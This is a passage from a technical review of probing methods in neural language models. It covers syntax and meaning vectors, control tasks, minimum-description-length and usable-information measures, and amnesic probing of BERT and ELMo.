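| Translation into six languages | Meaning | Dobbiamo osservare attentamente le regole |

To get a vector for a sentence's syntax, the researchers averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. These sentences have different meanings, so the average should keep mostly what they share. To get a vector for the sentence's meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They could then remove syntax or meaning from the sentence's vector by subtracting the part that points in the same direction as the corresponding average.

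A sentence has one vector per token, so the researchers also had to combine the vectors. They either joined the vectors of the last few tokens end to end, which preserves word order, or averaged them, which loses it.

To calculate their similarity score, they found the nearest other original to each original sentence and checked how close the two sentences' twins were to each other. They did the same starting from the twins. The score is 1 if nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two sets of sentences are arranged in unrelated ways. They used the same procedure for paraphrases.

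Syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer with the joined vectors and above 0.4 with the averaged ones. Removing the syntax vector lowered the score considerably. As a control, the researchers removed a different sequence's syntax vector, which mostly had a smaller effect. In the middle layers with joined vectors, however, the control also had a strong effect, which they could not explain.

Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and the score dropped clearly only at the last layer. Removing the meaning vector lowered the score most in the central layers, and lowered it more than removing an unrelated sentence's meaning vector did. This central peak seems to conflict with the mid-depth dip that Rizwan and colleagues found, but the models differ. Acevedo and colleagues also saw paraphrase similarity rise early and then dip in Gemma 3. The layers that represent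 meaning seem to vary between models.

The researchers then removed each kind of information and tested for the other. Removing meaning hardly changed the score for syntax twins, and removing the meaning of a random sentence had a similarly small effect. Removing syntax significantly lowered the score for paraphrases, especially in the central layers, and lowered it more than removing the syntax of a random sequence did. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that a sentence's grammatical structure survives when its meaning is removed, but that its meaning depends partly on grammar, for example on which noun goes with which verb.

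They also ran two tests that were more direct. In one, a linear probe identified a sentence's sequence of parts of speech. In the other, they checked how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences with the highest cosine similarity to it. The table gives the result at the best layer for each condition.

| Removed from the vectors | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
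| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Meaning of another sentence | 85% | 83% |
| Syntax | 10% | 90% |
| Syntax of another sequence | 81% | 85% |

These results are good evidence that syntax and word meaning are largely separable. Removing syntax nearly disabled the syntax probe, while removing meaning had no effect on it. But the asymmetry has disappeared, because removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find. This may be because the table reports only the best layer, which could hide damage in the middle layers.

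The neighbourhood score may also be partly responsible for the asymmetry, which is therefore less certain than the separation itself. If a chatbot tends to paraphrase sentences of the same form in the same way, say by turning active sentences into passive ones, then originals that are close because of their syntax will have paraphrases that are close for the same reason. Removing syntax would then lower the score even if the meaning were intact. The top-three test is less affected because it depends on finding one particular paraphrase.

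A sequence of parts of speech is also an imperfect stand-in for syntax. "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same sequence as "I liked the twist in the plot", but a different structure, because "with a spoon" describes the eating and "in the plot" describes the twist. Acevedo and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that each sequence usually had a single structure. They also point out that different sequences have different structures, which is all their comparison requires.

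A more serious limit is that twins can be similar without any information about structure. Most words' parts of speech can already be identified from their starting vectors, so joining the vectors of six words in order nearly gives their sequence of parts of speech. This probably explains why the score for twins is high from the first layers onwards, but it doesn't mean that the network has computed a parse tree by then. In Hewitt and Manning's experiment, trees were easiest to recover from BERT's middle layers.

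Together, the syntax and meaning vectors accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the central layers. The rest may be syntax and meaning that simple averages miss, or other information. The main results also held in two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, but only for short English sentences.

Syntax also came before meaning during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the syntax vectors accounted for up to half of the squared length very early, and the meaning vectors' share grew later. Li and Subramani similarly found that inflection was easy to decode from the earliest versions of Pythia and OLMo-2 they tested, while the encoding of word identity kept changing.

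### Predicting the vector from the features

A high probe accuracy shows that information is available, but not how much of the vector it accounts for. Scores for different properties are also hard to compare, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear model that predicts a network's vector from known features of the word. They measure its error as unexplained variance, the share of the variation among the vectors that the prediction misses:

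$$U = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}.$$

Here $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of the vectors' squared distances from their average.

The researchers then leave out one group of features, retrain the probe and measure how much $U$ rises. Suppose $U$ is 0.50 with all the features, 0.65 without the lexical ones and 0.54 without the syntactic ones. The unique contribution of the lexical features is then 0.15, and that of the syntactic features is 0.04. Anything that both groups could explain counts towards neither. This matters for parts of speech, which a probe can largely predict from word identity alone.

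The syntactic features included a word's part of speech, the type of its link to its head, its depth in the tree and its position in the sentence. The lexical features were static word vectors. At every layer of BERT and two speech networks, leaving out the lexical features increased the error more than leaving out the syntactic ones. Leaving out the syntactic features also increased the error, so syntax accounts for part of the networks' vectors that word identity does not.

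The size of the lexical share is less reliable, because the static word vectors had 100 dimensions and there were far fewer syntactic features. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors to 25 dimensions in one of the speech networks, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. With 10 dimensions, it fell to 29%. The word vectors also carry some grammatical information, and features of single words can't describe a whole parse tree, so the experiment probably understates the share of syntax.

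A probe's accuracy in identifying a feature can differ widely from the share of variance that feature explains. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a speech network to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the network's top layers better than the baseline, yet phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there. Information that explains little of the variance can still be important, because later layers may depend on it.

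## Did the network encode the property, or did the probe learn it?

A probe's accuracy depends on both the information in the network's vectors and what the probe learned from its training labels, and accuracy alone can't separate the two. For parts of speech, the evidence mostly suggests that the network encodes the property. Probes need far fewer examples to learn real tags than arbitrary ones, and they learn real tags more easily from a trained network than from one with random weights. But a probe can score surprisingly well without any grammar in the vectors, so raw accuracy overstates how much the network encodes.

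### Vectors that only identify words

Suppose a network represented each word type by a vector with a 1 in a position unique to that type and zeros everywhere else. These vectors would contain no grammatical information. Yet a linear probe would have a separate weight for every combination of word type and tag, so training could turn it into the lookup table that tags about 92% of the Treebank's words correctly.

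Contextual vectors give a probe even more information. If the vector for "back" also identifies the words around it, a strong probe can learn to infer the tag from them, as an ordinary tagger does. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling.

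### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem by testing how well the same kind of probe learns labels that have nothing to do with language. To build a control task for parts of speech, they randomly assigned one of the 45 Treebank tags to each word type, with common tags more likely. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "the" might always be labeled "adverb" and "dog" always "past-tense verb". They then trained a fresh probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels and tested it on new sentences.

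No network could have learned these tags in advance, and context doesn't help predict them, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. Its accuracy can't go far above the share of test words that also occur in the training data, about 97% for the Treebank. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on these control labels.

For dependency links, the task is to pick each word's head from the words in the sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A linear probe can't compare two words, so Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe, which scores each pair by multiplying one word's vector by a weight matrix and then by the other word's vector. The table shows their results for ELMo's first context layer.

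| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real links | Random links | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tags) or bilinear (links) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units is more than 21 points better on random tags. It has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 in the linear probe, so it can memorise much more. Its 0.1-point advantage on real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a nonlinear form.

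The linear probe also memorised a lot, probably because a fairly small number of common words make up most of any text. Selectivity measures how much the probe could have memorised, rather than how much it did. A probe trained on real tags doesn't need to memorise a word whose tag it can work out from the vector. So the linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that 26 points of its accuracy came from ELMo and the other 71.2 from memorising.

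The low selectivity for links is also a less serious problem than it looks. Random links may be easier to learn than real ones, because the control task has only three rules to choose from, whereas the real head can be any other word in the sentence. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy on real links by 3.3 points, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about trees.

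They also tried to make the larger probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, lowering accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6% and accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. The usual probes were evidently far larger than the task required.

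The selective linear probe confused adjectives with nouns more often than the larger, unselective probe did, as in "rental equipment". The larger probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the Treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined two clues, the final "s" and the capital letter, to form its own category.

### Which layer of ELMo is better at parts of speech?

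Several studies had found that ELMo's first context layer was better for tagging than its second. Hewitt and Liang also found that probes on the first layer were more accurate, but those on the second were more selective. They also tested a network that passed the vectors from ELMo's trained lowest layer through an LSTM with random weights.

| Vectors | Accuracy, linear | Selectivity, linear | Accuracy, hidden layer | Selectivity, hidden layer |
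|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the second layer's accuracy is 0.6 points lower than the first's on real tags and 6.0 points lower on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and that this helps the probe with real tags too. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy on real tags may have little to do with how well it encodes grammar.

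Two years later, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this explanation in *Conditional probing* (2021). They gave one probe the word's vector from ELMo's lowest layer, which doesn't depend on context. They gave a second probe the same vector joined to the word's vector from a higher layer, which does. The second probe's advantage shows what the higher layer adds to the word itself. A layer that encoded only the exceptions, such as the uses of "back" as a verb, would score badly in an ordinary test but well in this one.

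They measured each layer's advantage over the lowest layer as the drop in the probe's average loss, in bits (using base-2 logarithms). In the ordinary comparison, the advantage was 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. In the conditional test, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead over the second therefore shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so differences in access to word identity explained about half of it. Selectivity was a correct sign of a distortion in the ordinary comparison, but the second layer's higher selectivity did not mean that it encoded parts of speech better.

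Hewitt and colleagues applied the same test to RoBERTa, where ordinary probes show part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. They found that only the part already available from the word itself declines, while the part that depends on context remains available much deeper into the network. For names and sentiment, the test did not change the pattern across layers.

### Networks with random weights

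A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on real tags using the untrained LSTM in the last table, slightly more than it scored using ELMo's trained second layer. The untrained LSTM had learned nothing about context, but its random weights still mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe can learn from its labels which mixtures go with which tags.

An untrained network, which Hewitt and Manning also used in their tree experiment, is a better baseline than guessing the most common tag because it shows how well a probe can do with only the network's design and the probe's own training.

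The result depends heavily on which weights are random. The untrained LSTM kept ELMo's trained lowest layer, which already encodes much about word class. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, instead reset every weight in GPT-2. Part-of-speech accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8% with a linear probe and from 94.0% to 47.9% with a perceptron. The experiments also used different networks and corpora, and Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass through the data. Still, keeping the trained word vectors tests only what the network learned about context, while resetting every weight tests everything it learned.

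*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* proposes turning this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper's own example uses a BERT with random weights. A simple probe used the model's averaged vectors for 300 film-review sentences to predict, better than chance, whether the review was positive.

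Suppose a researcher trains the same probe on 99 copies of a network, each with different random weights, and the trained network scores higher than all of them. If training made no difference, the trained network would come first out of the 100 only 1% of the time. The researcher can also randomise one block of layers, or use a version of the network from partway through training, to test narrower claims. According to the paper, such tests remove some false findings from probing and make many of the remaining effects much smaller. A clearly higher score shows that training made the property easier to extract, but that could be a by-product of something else the network learned.

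### Counting the bits

Accuracy is often a poor way to tell whether the network encoded the property or the probe learned it. Probes on trained and untrained networks can score within a point of each other, and a strong probe does nearly as well on random tags as on real ones. Earlier researchers widened these gaps by using less training data or smaller probes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced these manual choices with a single measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

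The sender and the receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 1/2 and 3 bits when $p$ is 1/8. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the total also has to include the bits needed to share it.

The online code covers this cost indirectly. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using any probe, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on that block. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end of the data. If there are $B$ blocks and the first one holds $n$ labels, the total is

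$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} C_b, \qquad C_b = \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} -\log_2 q_b\left(z^{(j)} \mid h^{(j)}\right).$$

Here $C_b$ is the cost of block $b$, and $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it.

Suppose a researcher trains the same kind of probe on vectors from networks A and B, using 800 words and four possible tags. After training on all the words, both probes tag new text with 95% accuracy, but one reached that accuracy faster than the other.

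| Words sent | Words trained on | Bits per tag, A | Bits per tag, B | Total bits, A | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 200 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 50 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 50 | 300 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 80 | 400 |
| All | | | | 380 | 1,080 |

Without any probe, encoding the tags would take 1,600 bits. Network A's vectors reduce this to 380, and network B's only to 1,080. In A, words with the same tag probably lie close together, so the probe can find most of the pattern from 100 examples. In B, it has to learn many cases separately.

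Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and the same real and random tags that Hewitt and Liang used. The code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, no context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First context layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
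| Second context layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The code length shows that this layer still contains some information about parts of speech. Real tags took little more than half as many bits as random ones, because words with similar vectors often share a tag and the probe could generalise from one to another. The probe was less accurate on real tags because vectors without context can't settle the tag of a word like "back", which can be several parts of speech, whereas the control task gives each word a single tag.

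At the first context layer, real tags take about 0.1 bits each to encode and random tags take more than half a bit, compared with 5.5 bits without a probe. This layer also ranks above the second by code length, as it does by accuracy and the conditional test, but not by selectivity.

Voita and Titov also used a second method, the variational code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, so training favours probes with few units. For the first context layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random ones. The two methods gave similar total code lengths, which suggests that needing little data and needing a small probe are signs of the same regularity in the vectors.

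Code length was also more stable than accuracy. For the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones in eight of ten probe designs, while the code for real tags was shorter in all ten. The random seed also changed which of the two context layers had the higher accuracy.

Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's lowest layer and randomized all the weights above it. At the first context layer, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. For labelling phrases, the code lengths were 570,000 and 1,081,000 bits, compared with 1,149,000 for the lowest layer alone. Mixing neighbouring words through random weights thus helps a probe considerably with parts of speech but very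 little with phrase structure. The success of trained networks on phrases is therefore better evidence of learned grammar than their success on parts of speech.

Code length still depends on the type of probe and the size of the dataset, so 96,000 bits means little by itself. Code length is mainly useful for comparing layers, networks or labellings under the same conditions.

### The case for the strongest probe

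All of these methods assume that a probe which learns too much by itself is a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that it isn't. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a property $z$ and a vector $h$:

$$I(z;h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h).$$

Here $H(z)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the property without the vector, and $H(z \mid h)$ is the number still needed with it. No probe can have an average loss below $H(z \mid h)$, so $H(z)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the information the vector contains about the property. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, and there is no difference between learning the task and finding the property in the vectors.

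The argument has an awkward consequence. The vectors can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself, and Pimentel and colleagues add that two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors. In principle, then, the vectors are enough to reconstruct the sentence, and they must contain exactly as much as it does:

$$I(z; f_l(x)) = I(z; x).$$

A perfect probe would show only how much of a sentence's grammar can be determined from the sentence itself. That is a fact about the language, so the result would be the same for a network with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that searching for syntax in the vectors makes no sense if the goal is to measure mutual information.

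They also criticise control tasks because giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, so the best solution is a lookup table. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since people also have to memorise words to learn a language. To the objection that the larger probe got proper nouns wrong, they reply that it was more accurate overall, so the linear probe is misleading more often.

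They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 perceptrons of different sizes and kept the best. In English, specifying a word's part of speech takes 3.61 bits on average without a vector, 0.39 with fastText's vector and 0.23 with BERT's. BERT did better on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages, but it did better in all eleven on the type of a word's link to its head. Its largest advantage on link type was in English, where 0.45 bits remained, compared with 1.00 for fastText.

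In Turkish, BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech, and fastText's left only 0.23. According to the theory, this can't happen, because BERT's vector is enough to identify the word and therefore to look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes couldn't learn this from a limited training set. That is surely right, but it means their results depend on how easy the information is to extract, which their definition leaves out. They acknowledge this gap and call on researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

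An equation from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), which *Probe with Participation Trophies (2026)* summarises, helps to locate the disagreement. It splits a probe's average loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(z) - I(z;h) + \text{probe error}.$$

The last term is the average gap between the probe's probabilities and the best possible ones. $H(z)$ doesn't depend on the vectors. If Pimentel and colleagues are right that $I(z;h)$ doesn't change between layers either, every difference in loss between layers comes from this gap, which they treat as a nuisance to minimise.

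### Usable information

Earlier the same year, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had defined information in a way that accounts for how easy it is to extract. In the paper's example, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans, in the usual sense, as the decrypted text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though it is useless to anyone else.

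Their definition first fixes a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid h) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 g[h](z)\right].$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is how much the vector lowers this loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid h).$$

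If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing can increase it.

Suppose a vector has two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the property is whether they are equal. The vector determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the usable information for linear probes is 0, since each number by itself is uninformative. If the next layer adds the product of the two numbers as a third number, a linear probe can check its sign. The usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information hasn't changed.

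Hewitt and colleagues use this to reply to Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the mathematics but conclude that mutual information was the wrong quantity to estimate. In their view, a network is useful when it makes a property easier to predict, and an ordinary probe already estimates how much information its own class of predictors can use. This account better describes what researchers have been measuring, because it explains why layers with the same mutual information can have different scores. It also gives up the idea that a vector contains a single correct amount of syntax, since every result depends on the class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$.

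The theory doesn't determine which $\mathcal{V}$ to use. Belinkov describes a later proposal by Pimentel and colleagues to test probes of varying complexity and report how accuracy rises with complexity. If accuracy hardly rises, as for parts of speech in ELMo, the choice of probe matters little, but if it rises steeply, the full curve is more informative than a single probe's accuracy.

### Is a linear probe safe?

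Many researchers use linear probes because they seem too weak to learn a task by themselves. Their higher selectivity supports this, but 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows that even a linear probe can memorise a great deal. A linear probe also tests the narrow hypothesis that the property lies along fixed directions in the vectors, which makes its success stronger evidence than success on a broader hypothesis.

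A linear probe can also succeed because the vectors have many dimensions. If a network computes enough different functions of its input, even random ones, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrated this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* with small artificial networks whose inputs depended on two hidden quantities. A linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly from networks with about 100 random units, as it did from trained networks.

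They separated the two cases by predicting the vectors from the two quantities, much as Shen and colleagues did with their encoding probe. In networks of 1,024 units trained with a penalty on large weights, the quantities explained 99% of the variation in the vectors, compared with only about 20% in untrained networks. They explained 78% in networks trained without the penalty, although the ordinary probe did equally well on both kinds of trained network. The results for six pretrained image models fell between the trained and untrained extremes.

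The reverse test is very demanding for language. A word's vector reflects meaning, topic and much else besides grammar, so no single grammatical property is likely to explain most of it. But the experiment shows that a linear probe needs a random-weight baseline as much as any other probe does.

### Where control tasks go wrong

Li and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by not adding a separate classifier. In their method, probing by prompting, a frozen GPT-2 receives a sentence followed by the word in question and predicts a symbol that stands for the word's tag. They place 200 artificial tokens before the text and train only the vectors for these tokens.

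| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, GPT-2 with random weights | Random tags, GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Perceptron | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The two controls give conflicting results for prompting. On GPT-2 with random weights, prompting did barely better than always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. But it was the best at learning random tags from the trained GPT-2, which makes it the least selective of the three.

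Li and colleagues trace the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. When they replaced the trained GPT-2 with the random one, however, this accuracy fell sharply for all three methods. To learn a random tag for "dog", a probe first has to recognise "dog", which some vectors make easier than others. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is powerful or that the vectors identify words well. This is a sound objection to comparing selectivity across networks, but it matters less when researchers compare probes on the same vectors.

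The case for prompting as a cleaner probe is weaker. Its failure on the random network shows only that adjusting a few input vectors can't make that network useful. Prompting can still learn when it has a trained network's computations to draw on. It reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, which GPT-2 can't have encoded during its own training.

Control tasks also have to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression (2026)* studies how language models count the letters in words, and tests its probes on word types that never occur in the probes' training data. Memorised labels don't help with unseen words, so the paper argues that a control task would add nothing. Testing on separate words is a good safeguard where possible, although new words can still share endings and word pieces with the training words.

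In other cases, researchers have redefined what counts as a type. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed models for the probability of a word given the previous word. A probe could memorise this probability for each pair of words, so their control task assigned each pair a random value.

### Controlling for position in the text

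The shortcut doesn't have to involve words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied two models that wrote out their reasoning before answering a question. They patched the vector at each position in this reasoning into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe learned to predict these labels from the vectors.

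Vectors from early in the reasoning recovered the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by working out how far into the text a vector came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to check for this:

- The origin control gives all the vectors at the same position one random label. It is the direct equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task, with positions in place of word types.
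- The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, while the link between a particular vector and its label disappears.

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering vector above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the average score over 25 tasks was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control, so position alone explains little of the probe's success. For the other model, Qwen 2.5, the probe on questions about causes did poorly, scoring 0.524, only 0.042 above its within-position control.

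The within-position control is more informative than the origin control because it keeps the real shortcut and removes everything else. The origin control creates an artificial shortcut and measures how well the probe could exploit it. For parts of speech, the equivalent of the within-position control would be to shuffle the real tags among the occurrences of each word. "Back" would keep its usual proportions of nouns, verbs and adverbs, but the context would no longer indicate which was which. A probe could then do little better than the lookup table's 92% or so. The linear probe on ELMo would beat that control by about five points instead of 26, and those five points are the part of its score that depends on the sentence.

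## Does the network use the information that a probe finds?

A network uses some of the information that probes find, but not all of it, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which information the network uses. Researchers test this by changing the network's internal states and seeing whether its output changes. For example, changing the information about number (singular or plural) in a subject's vector can make a language model choose a different verb form, so the model uses at least part of what a number probe finds.

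A probe's score alone shows only that the vectors correlate with the property because, as Belinkov points out, the probe plays no part in the network's own task.

### Properties that can't help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples with mixed tenses. They then trained a perceptron to predict tense from each network's sentence vectors, and repeated the experiment with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. The table shows the probe's accuracy for an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, compared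 with 50% for guessing.

| Property | Trained on mixed sentences | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe scored almost the same whether or not the property could help the network. Memorised words can't explain the scores, because the verbs and nouns that carried the property in the test sentences did not carry it in the probe's training data.

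Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When an LSTM of this kind started from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random starting vectors, the network trained only on past-tense pairs scored about as well as its counterpart, 63.1% against 63.8%. The past-tense data probably included some pairs that weren't in the past tense, since the automatic method that selected them agreed with the probing dataset's tense labels only 89% of the time.

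Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. Networks judged whether one string of the letters "a" and "b" followed from another, which it did if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units encoded it less well, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps irrelevant details because nothing in training removes them.

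### Removing a property from the vectors

If a network uses a property, removing it should harm the network's performance. Suppose a linear probe predicts number from a weighted sum with weights $w$. Subtracting the part of each vector $h$ that lies along $w$ makes that sum zero for every word:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Let the vector for "keys" be $(5, 5, 2)$, the vector for "key" be $(-1, -3, -2)$, and the probe's weights be $(3, 4, 0)$. For "keys", $h \cdot w = 35$ and $\|w\|^2 = 25$, so the formula subtracts 1.4 times the weights, or $(4.2, 5.6, 0)$. For "key", it subtracts −0.6 times the weights.

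| Step | "keys" | "key" |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | (5, 5, 2) | (−1, −3, −2) |
| After removing the direction (3, 4, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | (0.8, −0.6, −2) |
| After also removing (0, 0, 1) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |

The first probe can no longer distinguish the two words, but a new one can, because the third number also differs. Researchers therefore train another probe on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common class. This 2020 method is called iterative nullspace projection. Rocchetti and Ferrara's review, *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, describes its original use, which was to remove information about gender and so reduce bias in a model's predictions.

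In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from the vectors in BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed as many random directions as they had removed for the property, since any large change to the vectors can make predictions worse. The vectors have 768 dimensions, and BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

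| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
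| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The evidence that BERT uses what a probe finds is clearest for the 12 coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five. A probe could also find phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time. But removing the boundaries did no harm, so BERT's final prediction doesn't depend on a linear encoding of them.

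Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, and concluded that a high probe score does not imply that the network uses the property. The result for phrase boundaries is enough to support this conclusion. The lack of correlation adds little, because with only six properties even a fairly strong relationship would not be statistically significant. The damage also increases with the number of directions removed, without exception, from 22 to 738, so it is not a clean measure of a property's importance. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties for this reason. For dependency links, removing random directions did nearly as much damage as the targeted removal.

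Removing a property can also remove other information. To test this, the researchers gave BERT back the correct label for each word, as a short extra vector, and retrained the output step. Accuracy recovered fully for the coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency links, so removing the links had also destroyed other information.

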